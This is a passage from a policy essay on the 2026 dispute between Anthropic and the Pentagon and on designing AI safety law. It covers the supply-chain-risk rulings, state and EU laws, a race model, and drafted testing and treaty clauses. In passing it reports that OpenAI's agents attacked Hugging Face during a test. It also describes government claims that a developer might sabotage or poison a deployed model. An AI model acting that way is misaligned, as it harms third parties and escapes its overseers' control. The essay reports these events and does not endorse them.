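Hegseth did not say which part of the Defense Production Act he had in mind. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) assumes it was Title I, which covers priority orders and allocations. It is legally harder for the government to make a company create a new product than to demand one the company already sells.

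If the government had demanded the existing Claude without the contractual limits, it could have argued that the product was unchanged and only the terms of sale were different. Anthropic could have answered that it did not offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. The regulations on priority orders give some support to a company in this position, because a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

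The power to allocate services would have suited the government better, because it lets the President set any conditions he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Presidents have barely used this power since the Korean War, so its limits are unclear. Rozenshtein thinks neither side was certain to win, but that the broad wording arguably favoured the government.

If the government had instead ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks, its legal case would have been weaker, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could have cited the Act's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology, but courts might have wanted clearer authorization from Congress for so large a power. They might also have had to decide whether training a model is a form of expression, in which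 case forced retraining could violate the First Amendment.

The threat of an order under the Act could work even if its legal basis was doubtful, because refusing such an order is a crime. Rozenshtein therefore expected that Anthropic would probably obey under protest while asking a court to intervene. Hegseth never issued the order, and according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by 27 February in favour of the supply chain designation. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since an order would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger.

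### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in early March, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The statutes define "supply chain risk" in similar but not identical words.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
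| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Does it require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because of the contract dispute |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin held that section 3252 concerns hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government at first claimed that the company might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation, but dropped this after Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. It then argued that Anthropic might poison a future version, but Lin pointed out that many other software suppliers could do the same. She found nothing to suggest that a company which had argued openly about a contract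 would turn to sabotage.

The department had also skipped safeguards in the statute and its own regulations. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his letters only asserted that none was available. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, which should have kept the person who wanted the finding from writing it. Michael wrote the assessment instead, although he was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March, two days after he finished a memo calling the company an unacceptable threat, he emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

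The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, had favoured the government from the beginning. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war. The department reaffirmed its designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*).

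In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 requires no bad motive. The National Law Review explains that, on their reading, Anthropic "manipulated" Claude when it trained the model to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but he thought the Act covered what a supplier does to a product, not why. He agreed with Lin's court that Anthropic had not acted like an adversary, but said this mattered only under the other statute.

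The majority also let Hegseth end all dealings with Anthropic instead of reviewing each use of Claude separately. It doubted that the designation had done the company much harm, since investors reportedly valued it at over $900 billion. It found that the government's need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections only after the designation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as covering only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that a broader reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked.

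Both readings are possible. The majority can point out that Congress wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary", and that "manipulate" is a more neutral word than "subvert". But under the majority's reading, "sabotage" and "maliciously" add very little, because nearly every act they describe would also count as manipulation. The National Law Review notes that the ruling could apply to software companies that can cut off customers for not paying or can send out updates. Henderson's reading would leave the department free to stop buying Claude. The government replies that ordinary purchasing rules would not stop Anthropic from working as a subcontractor, though Lin thought they probably could.

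The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, and the evidence supports each of them in part. Hegseth's post attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo listed the company's behaviour in the press as one reason the risk had grown. But the memo also listed Anthropic's insistence on its contract terms. Hegseth's ultimatum in February required the company to sign but not to stay silent, and the department had tolerated its public statements about AI safety for years. Lin answered that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public, and that government lawyers later said they would have distrusted Anthropic's models even if it had signed.

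### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also said that the department had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

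The government opposed the petition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant question of law (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to accept if the ruling reaches as far as the National Law Review fears. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The petition was still pending in late November, so the designation under section 4713 remained in force.

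### Restrictions built into a product

A company can write a use limit into its contract or train it into the model. The limits in the Pentagon dispute were contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude or stop a forbidden use, so it depended on the department to keep to the contract. A limit trained into the model would protect against a customer that broke its contract, but the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of training as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court relied on the model's past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved them. Unless the full court changes the ruling, training a limit into the model therefore carries more legal risk than writing it into a contract, even though the trained limit is more effective.

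Disclosing a restriction does not remove this risk under section 4713. It did help Anthropic under section 3252, and it lets a customer test the product and plan around what it will not do. A company can also avoid the telephone-call problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance, with conditions that the customer can apply itself. A contract might, for example, bar a drone from firing without a human decision but allow it to shoot down incoming missiles. The officer in charge would then know before an attack what the system could do.

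Anthropic faced a large penalty for keeping the limits, but could afford it. It told the California court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation on 19 November. A smaller firm that sold mainly to the armed forces might not have survived the same designation, and its directors would know this when deciding whether to refuse.

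Anthropic kept its promise, but this did not necessarily prevent the uses the promise covered. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. Other suppliers had reportedly already accepted the department's terms. One company's use limits apply only to its own models, so a customer can turn to another supplier for the uses they prohibit.

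Anthropic and the department still disagreed in November about the limits. The day after the flotation, Michael said on television that Anthropic forbade using Claude for weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), but according to RedState's account of the D.C. ruling, the company had allowed weapons development. Michael also said the department no longer used Claude for war activities, although it had kept using it for them during the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

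The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on an existing model and did not ask Anthropic to train a more dangerous one or release one early, so none of this tested a limit on development. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026, it first offered the model for defensive cybersecurity work and briefed officials beforehand. The government responded by discussing collaboration, perhaps because it was among those given access.

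A government in a closer race might be less patient. If it used the DPA to demand a model that a company had withheld as unsafe, the company would have a better argument than Anthropic had, because it could truthfully say that it supplied the model to no one. But the government could reply that the model already existed and needed no retraining. No court has decided between these arguments.

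## Designing AI safety law to survive a capability race

A company that withholds a dangerous model is following its own rule, which it can change and which does not bind its competitors. A statute can bind every developer in the country, which removes the usual excuse for abandoning such a rule. But the statute has to survive the government's own wish to stay ahead of other countries.

### How a race differs from a war

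Unlike most wars, a capability race has no recognised start or end, so an exemption "for the duration" would be permanent. People who want a rule lifted may also never have to ask for emergency powers, a request that would alert the rule's defenders.

The claimed need for a suspension is also harder to check. During the Second World War, National Park Service staff could visit aircraft factories to ask about their need for spruce. In an AI race, few people outside a rival's laboratory know how good its unreleased models are, and those who claim to know often want more freedom or money for themselves.

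The government that enforces a safety law may itself want to win the capability race. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News in November 2026, describes President Trump as a supporter of rapid development to stay ahead of China. He has encouraged companies to police themselves, though he has expressed openness to more safeguards. That month the Justice Department, which would probably have to enforce a federal testing law, announced a task force to coordinate its AI lawsuits. The task force will also advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

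AI also changes faster than most review cycles. A wildlife rule still protects the same whales at each annual review, but within a year AI companies may replace every model that a regulator has tested.

### Data-centre permits since 2025

Arguments about the AI race have already loosened rules unrelated to the dangers of AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called *Winning the Race*, and President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up permits for large AI data centres. The order, which declared no emergency and set no end date, told agencies to find more ways to exempt these projects from environmental review and to revise pollution regulations that slowed them down. It also asked the wildlife services to cover ten years of common construction work in a single consultation.

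In September 2025 the EPA announced that it would let companies build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they had an air pollution permit. Refusing the permit is harder once a company has put up the building. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI ran gas turbines at a data centre for about a year before the county issued a permit for 15 of them. Local officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need a permit.

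Electricity constrains AI companies, and some permits take longer than they should. But the executive order did not require anyone to show that saving a month on a permit would affect the country's lead over China. A testing rule would face a stronger version of the same argument about delay, because it delays the model itself.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. The Act still covers a military system that hospitals also use. But a company could build a separate version for the armed forces, and the Act would not require anyone to test it.

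Article 46 is much narrower. It lets a national authority put a specific high-risk system into use before its safety assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting life. The permission is temporary, the assessment has to continue, and other member states and the European Commission have 15 days to object. In an urgent case, the police can use a system first and apply for permission afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it at once and discard the results.

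Nobody has needed article 46 so far, because EU legislators postponed the duties it relaxes. Most of these were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force and moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Legislators did this partly because the technical standards companies would have to meet were not ready. A drafter can guard against such a delay with a simple interim rule that applies if the standards are late. The Act's separate duties on general-purpose models had already started in August 2025.

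### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. But the Act sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. Each company writes its own thresholds and can change them, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If a company dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did, the Act could require it to explain why but could not require it to keep the promise.

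Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in the top category. When four non-profit groups asked a California court in November 2026 to stop five companies from developing new models, they had to rely on the state's general law against unfair competition.

SB 53 also makes exceptions for the federal government. Its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out "lawful activity of the federal government", and the Act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The Pentagon might therefore be able to stop a company from publishing a safety report by putting a secrecy clause in a contract, without having to declare an emergency or explain why it needed secrecy.

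New York weakened its RAISE Act before it could take effect. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But Hochul had already agreed changes with the legislature because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", the firm reports in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and *New York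 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a new state office will be able to make further rules.

Illinois kept an audit requirement, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) treats as the main difference between its law and the other two. All three share the exclusion for lawful federal activity. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. But the company chooses the auditor, who checks whether it followed the Act and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

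### The threat of federal pre-emption

Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, all three state laws. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barring states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money.

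A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, but two states retreated before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate leader that a bill much like California's was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that the bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Federal pressure may not have been decisive in Colorado, where the governor had doubts about the Act when he signed it in 2024.

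Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the Illinois Act.

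Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 midterms, which improved the states' position. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), her new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to these changes. On 22 November, governors from both parties asked Congress to leave them room to protect consumers, workers and children, while Washington oversees national and international risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

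Technology companies fairly complain about having to comply with many different laws. But Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's bill, argued that a three-year freeze would be dangerous because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Neither he nor a privacy advocate on the panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year.

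### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to send their reports to an independent board committee.

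The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it was described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it has no common auditor and no single testing method.

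The accord may still be useful. It states that "it may make sense to codify these steps", and a company that already pays an outside evaluator will find it harder to argue that a law requiring one is impossible to follow. Until the steps become law, a company that abandons the accord risks only bad publicity.

| Measure | Main duty | Easiest way to suspend it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess high-risk systems before use | Legislators postpone the start date | Vote of EU legislators |
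| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Developer rewrites the framework | Published reasons within 30 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Developer rewrites the framework | State office with power to make rules |
| Illinois Act | California's duties plus a yearly audit | Legislators change the Act before audits start in 2028 | Vote of the legislature |
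| White House accord | Internal controls, outside evaluator, board committee | Company stops complying | Publicity |

### What the race model predicts

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

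A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), capped at 1. If all capabilities are known, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With μ set to 1, these formulas give the following average risks of disaster.

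| Race | Nobody's capability known | Everybody's capability known |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, and so, surprisingly, does more information. A leader that knows its lead is tiny gives up nearly all its precautions, whereas one that doesn't know the size of its lead has to set its precautions for an average race. A leader that knows it is far ahead can be careful, and Anthropic's current policy also allows for a pause in that situation.

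The model is much simpler than a real race. It assumes that teams race once, cannot make agreements, and agree on exactly how dangerous the technology is. It also assumes that the winner takes everything and that no government can punish anyone. The result on information concerns only what teams know about each other's capabilities, so it does not show that checking whether rivals follow safety rules is dangerous. An inspector could confirm that a company had completed its tests without revealing how capable its AI model was, though a published finding that the model can help make a weapon would also reveal its capability.

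### Does caution hand the lead to someone worse?

Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because less careful rivals might take the lead, which is also the main argument against limits in only one country. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if released untested and 5% if tested first, while a careless rival's model has a 30% chance. If testing gives the rival a 20% chance of getting ahead and releasing its model instead, the total risk is 80% × 5% + 20% × 30% = 10%, the same as without testing. Testing reduces the risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below 20%, or below about 9% if the rival's model has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

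The argument is therefore strongest against a long pause by a developer with a short lead, and much weaker against a 30-day test by one that is six months ahead. A statute also treats domestic competitors alike, so only foreign rivals can gain from the delay. A rule on sales can bind those rivals too if they want to sell in the same market.

Rival countries can all use this argument against each other, just as companies can. It also assumes that a rival's progress does not depend on the leader's. If the rival learns by copying released models, slowing the leader also slows the rival.

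A government that fears losing its lead can also protect it by restricting sales of advanced chips. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. Still, a government willing to approve those sales would have trouble claiming that the country could not spare a month for safety tests.

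### Promises that depend on rivals

A reciprocal commitment binds each side only while the other complies. Many countries' promises not to use poison gas had this condition. Such a commitment works only if each side can detect a breach before the other gains much from it.

Large training runs are among the easier things to check. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time, 100,000 such chips would take about 29 days to reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the California and Illinois laws. A data centre of that size uses a lot of power and is hard to hide. Inspectors could compare chip sales with declared data centres. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

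Better chips and methods will let developers build more capable models with less computing power, so any fixed limit will gradually become easier to evade. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, and to aim for definitions that people outside a company can verify. An international agreement would need the same provision. It would also need to provide access to test records, because counting chips cannot show whether a company tested the model it trained.

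An inspector verifying compliance at a data centre might steal a model or reveal to a rival how close the race is. The parties could reduce these risks by letting inspectors check records on site and report only whether each side had complied.

### A worked testing clause

A federal law requiring outside tests before release might read:

> No developer may release a frontier model, or let it act on outside computer networks, until an evaluator assigned by the Testing Office has tested it for the dangers listed in this Act. The evaluator shall finish within 30 days. The Office may exempt one named model for one named government operation. The Defense Secretary must first certify when the operation needs the model, which tests are unfinished, and why no tested model will do. A rival's progress alone is not a sufficient reason. The exemption ends after 90 days. The Office may renew it once,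 after the evaluator has reported any results so far. No exemption permits release to the public. On the day it grants an exemption, the Office shall publish the model's name, the unfinished tests and the end date, and shall send the Secretary's reasons to the intelligence committees of Congress. Any developer bound by this Act may ask the court of appeals to decide whether the Office and the Secretary have met these conditions. The court shall rule within 30 days. No order under the Defense Production Act excuses anyone from this section.

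The clause separates the official who wants the exemption from the one who grants it. Congress has considered placing such powers elsewhere. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, according to CIO Dive. The department has scientific expertise, but it also issued the Sable pipeline order. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bill that would let Homeland Security shut down systems capable of "catastrophic harm".

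A separate Testing Office could fail if the president replaced its head with someone who approved every request, or if Congress gave it too few staff to meet the 30-day limit. Developers would then press for permission to release untested models. A fee that developers pay to the Office instead of to the evaluator would help with staffing. It would also address the conflict of interest that Fiefia sees when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

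The Defense Secretary must name an operation in the required finding, because officials could claim on any day that China is catching up, and nobody could check it. Officials could still copy the same paragraph into every certificate or rely on secret intelligence. The Office would need staff who could read that intelligence and the confidence to reject weak requests.

The clause covers network access as well as release because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a rule limited to deployment would have applied too late. The clause could still fail if a developer wrongly believed its test environment was sealed, or if the list of dangers omitted a new one. A narrow exemption is also hard to police once the armed forces have a copy of a general-purpose model.

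California and Illinois both let developers remove information from published documents for national security reasons. The testing clause lists facts that the Office must always publish, although naming the unfinished tests could help an enemy work out which weaknesses to look for. For a few secret programmes, Congress might have to accept a report that goes only to its committees, and the public would have to trust those committees.

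Giving developers the right to sue lets competition help enforce the rule. A company that waited for its tests can show that it loses money when a competitor doesn't wait, so it should be able to establish standing more easily than a worried citizen. But it may prefer to seek its own exemption than challenge its rival's. Judges may also defer to the Defense Secretary, and a 90-day exemption could expire before an appeal, leaving the case moot.

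The test only produces information, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed giving the government the power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models. That power would offer more protection than a test, but it would also give the government more reason to want an exemption. A later Congress could also repeal the whole clause with one sentence in a funding bill.

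### How long an exemption should last

Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take, doubles every four months. It would then grow eightfold in 12 months. If models can manage a two-day task when the Office grants a 12-month exemption, new models could manage a 16-day task by the time it expires.

| Period | Growth if doubling takes four months | Growth if doubling takes seven months |
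|---|---|---|
| 30-day test | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 90-day exemption | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 12-month exemption | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 16-month EU delay | 16-fold | 4.9-fold |
| Three-year pre-emption | 512-fold | 35-fold |

Developers can make an exempted model more capable by adding tools or training it further, and people find new uses for it. The clause should therefore end an exemption as soon as the developer materially changes the model. Otherwise, officials who exempted a model they understood could apply that exemption to a changed version they do not understand.

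A period shorter than 90 days would limit the growth further, but officials would have to start preparing a renewal almost as soon as they received the exemption. Frequent renewals also tend to become routine, which is why the limit of one renewal matters. A developer could evade that limit by giving a slightly altered model a new name, so the Office should treat versions trained from the same original model as one model.

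### An exit clause for an international agreement

The bar on leaving the mine treaty in wartime gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave while they were at peace. An AI agreement that nobody could leave would have the same problem, and without a declared war it would have no obvious moment to apply the bar. But if a country could leave at once, it might prepare secretly and give notice when it was ready to race. A middle course would let a threatened country match its rival without leaving:

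> A party may exceed the training limit if the inspectorate certifies that another state has done so, but only by as much as that state has. It must return to the limit within 60 days of the inspectorate certifying that the other state has returned. If the inspectorate does not decide within 30 days of a complaint, the complaining party may publish its evidence and exceed the limit for 90 days. Duties to test models and admit inspectors continue during any suspension. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, and all its duties continue until the notice expires.

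The clause also covers states outside the agreement, so a party would not have to watch a non-member pull ahead. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow about 2.8-fold during the six-month notice period. The notice gives other parties time to react, but a government that feared a sudden breakthrough might leave early.

The inspectorate is the weakest part of the clause. It may be unable to inspect a state that never joined, and powerful members could delay its decisions. A party could then make a false accusation and use the 90-day provision to cheat. Publishing the evidence would expose a crude lie but might not settle an honest disagreement. If each side kept matching what it thought the other had done, the limit would rise step by step, although inspectors could still inspect the parties' data centres and their new models would still require testing.
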